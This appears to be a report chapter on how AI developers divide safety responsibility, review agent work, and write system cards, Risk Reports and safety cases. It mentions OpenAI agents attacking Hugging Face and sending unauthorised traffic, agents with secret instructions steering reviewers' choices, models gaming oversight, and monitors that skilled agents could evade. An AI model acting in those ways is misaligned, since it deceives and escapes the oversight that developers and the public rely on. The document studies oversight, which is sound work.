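While OpenAI was assessing Astra, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The team had been responsible for assessments like Astra's. It worked out whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

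OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin added the denial to the article and conceded that the outlet should have asked for comment first.

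Both sides describe work divided by subject under senior specialists, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Constantin objects that no single team now has a complete overview. OpenAI could answer that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group both do.

The objection still has some merit, because some dangers span several subjects. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills that can work alone for long periods could get around the company's monitoring, and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist might treat this as a question about software flaws, while a biologist might assume that the monitoring works. Someone has to connect these two views before the report reaches the people who decide. It is unclear whether the reorganisation made this harder, and OpenAI did classify Astra cautiously a few weeks later.

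### Why more reviewers may add little

A long approval chain is reassuring because each reviewer might catch what the previous ones missed. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain hazard 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

If all three reviewers rely on the same file, and the file omits the hazard 20% of the time, none of them can find it in those cases. In the other 80%, the chance that all three miss it is still 2.7%. The total chance that they all miss it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%, roughly eight times as high as before. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because the total can't fall below 20% however many there are.

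Letting one of the three reviewers test the model directly would help far more. If that reviewer misses the hazard 30% of the time whether or not it is in the file, the chance that everyone misses it drops to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 8%. Hazards that the file leaves out are probably harder to find, but even if the reviewer missed 60% of them, the overall chance would be about 14%.

The real chains look more like the second case than the first. OpenAI's advisory group and leadership work largely from reports compiled by staff, and at Anthropic the chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust all read the same Risk Report. Both companies have partial remedies. OpenAI's group can order further tests or seek independent expert opinion, and Anthropic circulates the internal criticism and sometimes brings in outside reviewers.

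Safety reports can omit a hazard even when nobody is hiding it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic between its agents in May, two months before an audit revealed what the traffic meant. A committee of any size that reviewed the company's safety reports in June would probably have found nothing alarming in them.

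### A named person or executive discretion

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control because organisations give it away, one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to say no, and not because AI takes it. By control they mean that some identifiable person can notice when something is badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo the step, and will face consequences for failing to act. They model this on a rocket launch, in which controllers ask each station in turn and any station can hold the rocket by answering "no-go", without having to win an argument first.

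They want every developer to say publicly who can stop a model. Under their standard, the answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that outsiders could measure, and either describe a stop that somebody has used or tested or admit that nobody has. "OpenAI leadership" fails because it doesn't name a person. "Responsible Scaling Officer" also fails unless the company says who holds the post.

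Each important decision would also be recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be undone. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker. Only an independent supervisor would hold the names of objectors, so that junior staff could object safely. If somebody overrode a warning, the record would include their name.

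The supervisor would be a team inside the company with as much access as employees, paid from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. It could halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. Developers would also publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They would publish a rule, fixed in advance, for which checks must finish before the next step. The paper proposes that companies only publish for now, with the binding powers to come through later contracts and laws.

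There are serious arguments for leaving the decision to executives. Somebody has to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and an officer who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products will tend to refuse too often. Delay can also cause harm. The skill that lets Astra attack software also lets defenders find the same flaws first, so holding it back leaves some systems exposed for longer. Executives can also act quickly. OpenAI paused work on Astra within a day of the first finding. Finally, many people contribute to a release, so holding one person responsible could make that person a scapegoat and excuse everyone else, which is another form of the problem of many hands.

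Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate some of this. They warn that a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, and they want any later review to judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. The record would show what each person contributed, so the named person would not have to answer alone for a failure of the whole institution. They also acknowledge that a power to stop can go unused. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest powers. They concede that the theories they draw on don't establish that their proposals would work.

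The need to act quickly is a reason to let one executive stop a model, but not to let one executive release it. A company can reverse an unnecessary pause, losing some time and money, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a bad release. A sensible rule would therefore let either of two people stop a model, require both to approve a release, and allow only the board to remove the second person. Anthropic is already close to this rule and could largely meet it by stating who can remove its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI would have to give someone below the chief executive a real veto, or require its board's safety committee to approve each major release in advance.

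## How responsibility is divided among teams and AI agents

The people who approve a release judge work that several other teams finished weeks or months earlier. Besides product and safety teams, a typical AI developer has a data team that gathers and filters the text a model learns from, a training team that rewards the behaviour the company wants, a policy team that writes rules for what the model may answer, and lawyers who check contracts and legal risks.

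Suppose the company's chatbot gives confident but wrong answers about medicine doses. The data team filtered out everything on its list, but the list didn't include outdated dosing tables. The training team rewarded answers that human raters liked, and the raters preferred confident ones. The policy team banned diagnosis but didn't think of dosage. The lawyers added a disclaimer. The product team assumed that the safety team had tested medical answers, but the safety team had spent its time on biological weapons and hacking, as the company's safety framework required. Every team did its job and could reasonably believe that wrong doses were someone else's responsibility, which is a common form of the problem of many hands.

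### What staff report about their work

Most of what outsiders know about this kind of work comes from asking the people who do it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of company staff who deal with "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Of these studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 people on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used observation of people at work, and only two used controlled experiments. The literature is therefore much better evidence of how staff see their jobs than of what happens to the products. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they are partly describing their own industry.

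The review reports progress since the early studies, in which responsible AI work usually depended on a few volunteers who cared about it. Since 2023, researchers have found more dedicated posts, routine tests and review committees, and some companies now count good documentation in performance targets. But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies prioritise building and launching AI over this work. The same complaints about authority, incentives, time and staffing recur from 2019 to 2025.

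### Who has the authority to fix a problem

Staff who find a problem often can't make anyone fix it. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviews ran from February to July 2023, so they may not reflect current practice. Several interviewees lost their jobs around that time.

These ethics staff generally had no product of their own, so they had to find product teams that would work with them, often through personal contacts. They could measure a problem without getting in anyone's way, but the product team decided whether fixing it took priority over new features and launch dates. One interviewee joined a major project three months before launch and recalled being told: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company already had well-defined ethics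 guidelines and release procedures.

Many of the interviewees accepted this arrangement. They thought their job was to supply analysis, and that they lacked the background to weigh harms against a product's benefits. When they wanted a fix, they presented the problem as a legal risk or a defect in the product. This worked for problems that fitted either description, but others rarely got attention.

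Earlier research described product managers as gatekeepers, because engineers and ethics staff believed they had to convince product managers before anything could change. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) found that product managers often didn't think the decision was theirs. They saw their role as keeping to standards that more senior people had set. The study, funded by Google, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries.

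Some managers, usually at larger companies, assumed that specialist teams had already dealt with ethics. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said, after complaining about the number of teams and the amount of bureaucracy a product had to go through. Smith and colleagues ask who ultimately decides if engineers think product managers do and product managers think their superiors do. An executive who signs the release may in turn assume that the teams below have already decided.

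### What companies reward

In the survey, 77% of respondents said that they or their teams were unclear about what responsible use of AI looks like, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A manager who delays a launch to investigate a possible harm faces the consequences of the delay immediately, but if the investigation prevents the harm, nobody may notice.

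People mostly took the steps they could take alone. About 47% said they had considered data privacy and taken steps to protect it, but only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had tested one by attacking it. Audits and attack tests usually need money, trained staff and a manager's agreement.

Smith and colleagues report that organisational support made some practices up to fourteen times more likely. The figure is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, and it compares people whose employers had a policy on generative AI with people whose employers had none of the supports in the survey. If 5% of the people without support tested AI tools by attacking them, fourteen times the odds would mean that about 42% of the people with a policy did, or roughly eight times the share. The survey also can't show that the policy caused the testing, because a company that worries about safety will probably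 both write a policy and pay for tests.

Regulation doesn't always correct these incentives. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) quotes an engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company who said the company put shareholders first and aimed to be only "the second least" compliant on AI safety. The engineer reasoned that regulators would target the least compliant company.

### Time and staff

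According to Deng and colleagues, responsible AI staff usually have to work within the timetable and budget that product teams set. They run shallow tests because they have no time for deeper ones, and many fear that their work is turning into box-ticking. Companies tend to assign engineers to building models first, which leaves few for testing them. These problems are worse at start-ups, many of which have no dedicated team and are struggling to survive.

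Ren and colleagues give an example from red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave before attackers do or users do so by accident. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work, including five university researchers. The average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

Eleven interviewees described tests that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a late launch. One tester said the boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team found a basic flaw in a weather prediction system that the defenders could not repair, and the leadership ordered the testers to stop their attacks.

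The testers were also often outnumbered and junior. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At a social media company, four people checked an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. Each had a separate list of keywords to monitor, and their meetings covered only those keywords, so nobody was responsible for catching harmful comments that used none of the listed words.

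Seventeen interviews in one country can't show how common this treatment is, but the pattern fits the wider review. It suggests that a company can weaken a safety team without overruling it, by involving it late and keeping it small.

### The case for specialist teams

Companies should keep their specialist teams rather than make everyone responsible for everything, because expertise is scarce. More than 120 of the studies in the review found that even people whose job included responsible AI often lacked the necessary knowledge. Some tried to remove sex bias from a system by deleting people's sex from the data, although other details can still reveal it. Others ran every fairness test in a software toolkit without understanding what each measured. In the early studies, before many companies had specialists, developers sometimes discovered bias "by happenstance".

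Separating testers from developers can also make tests more independent. One university researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for the faults the developers already expect. This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible, and a separate team would help with the problem.

Formal roles can also give specialists more influence. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had a stronger negotiating position at companies where every product had to pass a review before release and particular people had to approve each stage. Product teams there expected the review and had to think about harms in advance. Ethics staff would lose that influence under an informal arrangement in which everyone shares responsibility and no one's approval is required.

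The three interview studies don't show whether specialisation catches more problems, because none compared the flaws that a separate team and a mixed team found in the same product. The growth in specialist posts isn't evidence of safer products either, and Deng and colleagues warn that it can turn into symbolic compliance. Most of the research also concerns older predictive systems, such as credit scoring, rather than generative AI. The review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as organisations that researchers still need to study, and it is unclear how far findings from other companies apply to them.

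The evidence more consistently supports a narrower claim, that specialists achieve little if nobody has to act on their findings. A company could keep its separate safety team and still require the product manager to fix each problem the team finds or give a reason for not fixing it. That would address the assumption that somebody else has approved the product, and would cost far less than retraining every product manager as a safety expert.

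Some gaps in responsibility arise between companies. A business that builds a service on another company's model may know little about how the developer trained it, while the developer may know little about the service's users. The review borrows the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who decided what. Better job descriptions at either company won't remove that horizon, because another company holds the missing information.

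### When AI agents do the work

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work that people used to divide among themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls the transfer of AI research and development to such agents "Handoff". The report, which the safety organisation Apollo Research published in November, distinguishes the transfer of work from the transfer of review and of decisions.

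Carrying out the work is the part that has shifted most to AI agents. According to Anthropic's own figures, collected by Pistillo and colleagues, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase as of November 2026. Claude also "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct them and approve the results. For more than 90% of the work, agents at least completed large parts under close direction. Anthropic reported no category of work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

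When AI agents write code, what it means for an engineer to be responsible for that code changes. An engineer who writes a program usually knows why each part is there and can explain it when something goes wrong, but one who approves an agent's program may know only that it passed the tests. Anthropic has acknowledged that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". If a second agent reviewed the program, the engineer may be relying on a summary of a check that no person made.

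Organisations have a strong economic reason to remove more human checks. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for writing code and two for human review. If agents cut the writing to half a day, the project takes two and a half days. Review still takes two days, but its share of the total rises from a fifth to four-fifths. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: once most of a process is fast, the slow part determines the speed of the whole. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. A session that never had to wait would take about a fifth of the time, so each remaining human check looks like a more significant delay.

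Review is moving to agents too. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week as possibly harmful. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore review less than 0.01% of all agent activity for safety, though this figure covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and engineers see more of the agents' output in their ordinary work. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers working at the normal pace would need about two years to read them. The company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency, but it would have to find people who understood the records.

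In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after a person was involved, so a company that wants to respond faster may need to decide who can stop a run as well as who watches it.

### Why a person still has to answer

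When several teams share a task, a board or a court can at least question the people in them, but it can't usefully question or punish an AI agent. Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability relies on people's lasting dislike of losing their jobs, status or freedom. A company can make a model respond to penalties, but it can just as easily remove the response or erase the model's memory of them. They conclude that an organisation must make people responsible for everything its AI systems do. They write about public bodies, but their conclusion applies equally to companies.

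Naming a person responsible for each agent isn't enough. Schmitz and Bryson cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human overseer who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Schmitz and Bryson want people who work with AI to be able to verify that it works correctly, and they think this is possible without understanding the model's internals. For example, if an AI system marks where two documents disagree, a person can check by reading them.

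Research is harder to check than software. A person can test whether a program runs, but may not learn for months, if ever, whether an agent chose the right experiment. Pistillo and colleagues expect human review to weaken as agents take over more abstract tasks, because reviewers may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. If that happens, Schmitz and Bryson's condition would require a company to slow down or to let people keep choosing the research questions.

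They also give a reason to keep a variety of people involved. Public officials interpret rules differently, and some question orders or report wrongdoing, which helps to correct an institution's mistakes. Many copies of one model don't provide that variety. A hundred copies reviewing the same code may have much the same blind spots, just as reviewers in a chain of approval can when they all rely on one file.

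### Which decisions to keep with people

People still make the most consequential decisions at AI companies. The body of the Handoff report states that people retain the major decisions to go ahead or stop, and that the transfer of such decisions may begin soon. Its summary, however, infers from Claude's 26% share that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. The figure doesn't support that, because a person still has to approve the work when Claude "leads" a task.

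Pistillo and colleagues want each company to publish a list of the decisions that it will not delegate, however capable its agents become. Their candidates include:

- starting an expensive training run or greatly enlarging an experiment;
- releasing a model to the public or putting it to use inside the company;
- weakening the supervision of AI agents;
- choosing which version of a model to develop further;
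- delaying or pausing work because of a risk assessment;
- shutting down agents or training runs, and retiring models.

Weakening the supervision of an AI agent should need a person's approval, because an agent that could authorise it would be setting the limits on its own conduct. A person should be able to shut down an agent at any time, but a rule that only people may do so could delay an urgent stop. It would be safer to let automated systems stop work but allow only people to restart it. Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but has not said which ones.

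### Whether reviewers form their own judgement

A list of decisions reserved for people does little good if they approve whatever agents put in front of them. This risk is older than AI, since managers who choose among options prepared by their subordinates tend to ratify the recommendation. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which each participant worked with an AI agent that had secret instructions to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't measure the agents' influence, which depends on how often participants would have chosen the same option unaided, but it is high enough to cause concern.

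The report proposes that a company test its reviewers directly by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers override. Other fields already run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the testers already know.

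A reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on this test, so the company would also have to report how many sound proposals its reviewers turned down. Major decisions are also rare, so a good score is weaker evidence than it seems. A reviewer who misses one flawed proposal in five would still catch ten out of ten about 11% of the time. People also tend to be more careful when they suspect a test, so their scores would probably overstate how well they normally review.

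Even so, a rough measurement would be an improvement, because Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review agents' work at AI companies. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo has tested automated monitors for both companies, so it might gain business if such tests became standard, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

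### What companies disclose

Companies now publish figures on their use of agents voluntarily, at irregular intervals and in units they choose themselves. Anthropic gives the share of work at each level of automation across the whole company. OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at different kinds of research task, and says its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The two companies' figures can't be converted into each other. System cards don't provide comparable figures either, because they describe a particular model at release, not how the company divides its research between people and agents.

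A company-wide average can also hide the most important cases, in which agents lead a whole project with nobody closely involved. If agents lead a quarter of all the work, they might lead a few tasks in every project or every task in a few projects, from choosing the question to judging the result. Pistillo and colleagues therefore ask companies to report the level of automation for each type of task and to identify any line of research in which agents lead every step. They also ask for a description of every case in which an agent made a decision that the company had reserved for people.

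## Reports and internal records

Before an AI developer releases a model, its staff usually write down why they think the release is safe. The public sees some of this, but much more stays inside the company in test logs, sign-offs, objections and meeting notes, which a board, a regulator or a court may ask for years later. If any of these bodies gets a thin or misleading account, it will ask the wrong questions, so it matters who writes the documents, what the documents leave out and how the duty to write them affects the work.

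### From datasheets to system cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their properties and limits. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for the datasets used to train AI. A dataset's creators would explain why they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned it and which uses to avoid. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document describing a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people.

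These formats suited models with one task, such as recognising faces. A chatbot has no short list of intended uses, and its behaviour depends partly on the filters and software around the model. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) points out that components can behave differently when combined, which is a reason to describe the whole system. OpenAI did this in March 2023 by publishing a system card with GPT-4. Risk Reports and safety cases came to AI later.

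| Document | Who writes it | When | What it may leave out | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The people who built the dataset | When they share the data | Whatever they choose | The data, if public |
| Model card | The model's developers | At release | Whatever they choose | Test scores, if the model and the tests are public |
| System card | The developer's staff | At release, with later corrections | Whatever the company chooses, within the law | How the released model behaves, but not the internal tests |
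| Risk Report | Anthropic's subject experts | Every three to six months | Legal, commercial, dangerous or private material, among other things | Whether the reasoning holds together and agrees with earlier reports |
| Safety case | The team that wants to go ahead | Before the step it justifies | Depends on who receives it | Very little, unless the company publishes it |

The people who write system cards have to meet launch dates. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved between launches too fast for staff to take proper care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account alone can't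 establish how careful the company is, but few people were better placed to see how much time the reports got.

Companies also correct system cards after publishing them. OpenAI (2026) revised some of Astra's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September, almost three weeks after the launch. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a mistake that a careful reader could have spotted in its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the underlying chapter gave it as "very low".

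Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with an error that only insiders could have spotted. Three days later, the company clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system, which changes how much reassurance the test offers. Anthropic and OpenAI both date their corrections, so readers can at least see what they were wrongly told.

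### What a Risk Report must contain

A system card describes one model, while a Risk Report covers the dangers from Anthropic's models and conduct as a whole, as they stood on a stated "coverage date". In October 2025, before Anthropic made these reports compulsory, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, along with a review by two of their colleagues and another by METR. The report put the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Much of its evidence was more than two months old when it was published. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the coverage date can be at most 30 days before publication.

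For each threat, the policy requires the company to explain in its report why it chose to assess it, give the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. The company must also say whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that in doing so Anthropic could signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

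If Anthropic describes a safeguard in one report, it must either keep following that description or track the change and disclose it, generally in the next report. It must also acknowledge in each report any goals it missed from its safety roadmap. System cards have no required follow-up of this kind, so a company can drop a safeguard between two models without anyone having to compare the two system cards.

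Anthropic can redact parts of a report to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous details from the public or respect people's privacy, and the list is open-ended. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) withheld commercially sensitive text only where no matching public benefit justified revealing it. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to minimise redactions but doesn't set this condition for withholding commercially sensitive text. Outside reviewers must consider whether the redactions strike a fair balance, but most reports don't require an outside review.

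The policy defines a report as "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. This is a good definition, but the policy requires outside review of such a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Below that threshold, Anthropic may publish a report that readers can't evaluate, provided it discloses that each redaction exists.

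The table of contents of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists an entire appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know it exists but not what it is about. METR reviewed one section of the report, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence METR had used from an earlier round: five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The answers may have been the greater advantage, since readers who doubt a sentence in a published document can't get an answer from the document itself.

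### The August 2026 report, part by part

Anthropic published its next Risk Report, a 186-page document, on 14 August 2026. Its coverage date was 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows.

The policy requires the company to assess four threats. The first is that AI could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The second is that it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design new ones. The other two are sabotage by a misaligned AI system that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research. The list omits hacking, which OpenAI treats as one of its three main risks, so the report gives no overall rating for the danger that people use Claude to attack computers.

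Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that recent cybersecurity incidents had led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment. The company also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which it did not plan to release. System cards accompany released models, so Anthropic might never have written one for Model 2. The evidence on automated research was weaker than before because the best task-based tests had become too easy for the models.

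Anthropic relies on classifiers, separate AI programs that block exchanges about dangerous biology. The company disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without these classifiers over eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them, so the danger was probably much lower than if the exchanges had been with the public. But the classifiers were already missing when the company wrote its February report, and neither the staff who drafted it nor the executives who approved it knew.

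Anthropic raised its residual risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and downgraded its February verdict on known kinds of weapon. None of the ratings rose above "low". The scale has so few words that a large change in the evidence can produce little or no change in the rating. The system card mistake in June had involved the same two words, so a reader who saw only the summaries could easily have confused a copying error with a real reassessment.

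The company decided to continue. Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly, though it was holding back Model 2. The part of a Risk Report that weighs risks against benefits is the hardest to check because the two have no common unit. Nobody can subtract a "low" chance of catastrophe from the value of faster medical research, and most of the people who would suffer the catastrophe don't share in the company's revenue. An outsider can still ask whether the company uses the same benefits to justify more risk in a later report with worse ratings.

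In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he had doubted that the reports would be useful but changed his mind after reading this one. He found a lot of new information that the company didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. He came away slightly reassured, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check. The contractor gap is some evidence in the company's favour, since a company that wanted to hide its failures would have omitted that one first. It also shows that a company can report honestly and still be wrong about its own safeguards, which matters more for anyone relying on the next report.

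### Safety cases before training continues

Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends them for AI, both in companies' own rules and in government regulation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call a safety case a "defensible" argument in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. This distinguishes it from a system card, which can list test results and leave readers to draw conclusions. A safety case has to state its conclusion, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so that critics can challenge specific claims.

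A developer's claim that its chatbot won't help an amateur build a biological weapon might depend on three smaller claims: the filters catch nearly all dangerous requests, every exchange passes through the filters, and nobody can steal the model. The developer could have excellent evidence for the first claim without anyone having checked the second. Anthropic's contractor gap was a failure of this kind. A safety case would have required somebody to write down the second claim and give evidence for it, though this might not have revealed the gap.

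Breaking the argument into separate claims also shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and the company is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% (0.95 to the power of ten). A case built from backup safeguards, any one of which would prevent the harm, is much stronger, provided the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for applying safety cases to AI training. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or reactors, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. The guidelines require a team to write a case before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The case must cover how the team trains the model to behave well, keeps it inside its sandbox,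 and watches for trouble. The journalist Bu Shuqing summarised the guidelines in detail for Chinese readers in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

A second person then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. This is stricter than OpenAI's procedure for releases, in which the advisory group can only recommend. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

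OpenAI's safety case comes at a better time than a Risk Report. Anthropic may explain in August a decision it made in June, whereas an OpenAI team would have to persuade its critics before the computers start running. The dissent report is also a good idea because it assigns someone to disagree. But the guidelines offer the public much less than a Risk Report does. Internal overseers and auditors would see the safety case, while outsiders are promised only the findings of completed investigations into serious incidents.

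OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to change them within weeks. On 18 November it described its controls more broadly in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from sandboxes in research to monitoring after release. In October it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the safety cases programme, and two other employees, as the three recount in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

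### How complete the disclosures are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and who uses their models after release and with what effects.

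The fall in scores overstates the change, because the researchers added harder questions and included several companies for the first time. The scores also measure whether a company answers a question, not whether the answer is true or the model is safe, so a company could score well by candidly describing very bad practices. Even so, the pattern suggests a weakness in system cards, which concentrate on tests before release, when people harmed by a model would mostly want to know what it did afterwards.

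### How keeping records changes the work

Each published report has a much larger set of internal records behind it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, such as logs of what a model did and who used it, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments, test criteria and training manuals. Software can produce most logs automatically, but a person usually has to write down reasons, as when an engineer adds a note to explain a change to the code. An AI agent can write both the code and the note, in which case the note no longer shows what any person was thinking.

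Chappidi and colleagues argue that people have to reorganise work before anyone can record it, and they call this reorganisation and its side effects "accountability capture". They build on the computer scientist Philip Agre, who described in 1993 how companies rearrange activities so that computers can track them. Agre divided the process into five phases: analysing the activity into units, setting rules for how the units fit together, getting people to work that way, installing the means to collect the data, and using the results to make further changes.

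Chappidi and colleagues illustrate this with a company that uses an algorithm to check whether staff come to the office and meet their targets. The law may forbid dismissal without good cause, so the company's lawyers want records showing that the algorithm is fair. Managers first decide which parts of each job to count, so a requirement meant to protect workers also helps define their work. They then decide how often to check entry badges, add permission for monitoring to employment contracts, have technical staff document the system, and later adjust its thresholds. Employees who learn what the system counts may adapt to it, but they may also use the records to challenge the system.

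The same could happen to safety testing. Suppose a developer's policy requires a record of every test, with the model version, the prompts, the score and the approver's name. Planned tests are easy to record this way. An engineer who spends an afternoon exploring a model because something seems odd has no score to enter and gets no credit for the work. Over a year, staff would probably run more planned tests and explore less, although exploring often turns up problems that nobody thought to test for.

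Anthropic has an unusually ambitious plan to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development activities and has AI search the logs for security threats, training that departs from the company's published principles, and concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. A company could reasonably want this after July's attack by OpenAI's agents. But an engineer who knows that software reads every message for concerning behaviour might hesitate to write that a safety test was a sham. The plan would work better if the company also published what the software is allowed to flag and who sees the results.

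AI agents can adapt to records too. In the Astra system card, OpenAI tracks how often a model reasons in its working notes about how the company will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for when the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. Agre wrote about people in factories and offices, but anyone reading records of AI agents faces a similar problem, because the recorded behaviour may be partly a response to being recorded.

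### What a hundred practitioners reported

To find out whether this happens in practice, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who work with algorithmic systems. Of the respondents' organisations, 87% kept records automatically and 47% also kept them by hand, so in about half of the organisations the reasons behind a decision may survive only in emails and people's memories.

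Fifty-eight percent of respondents said that keeping records had changed the organisation, and most of those thought the change was for the better. This tempers the theory, which can make record-keeping sound like a trap. People had reasons to like it, since good records help staff repair faults and understand earlier colleagues' work.

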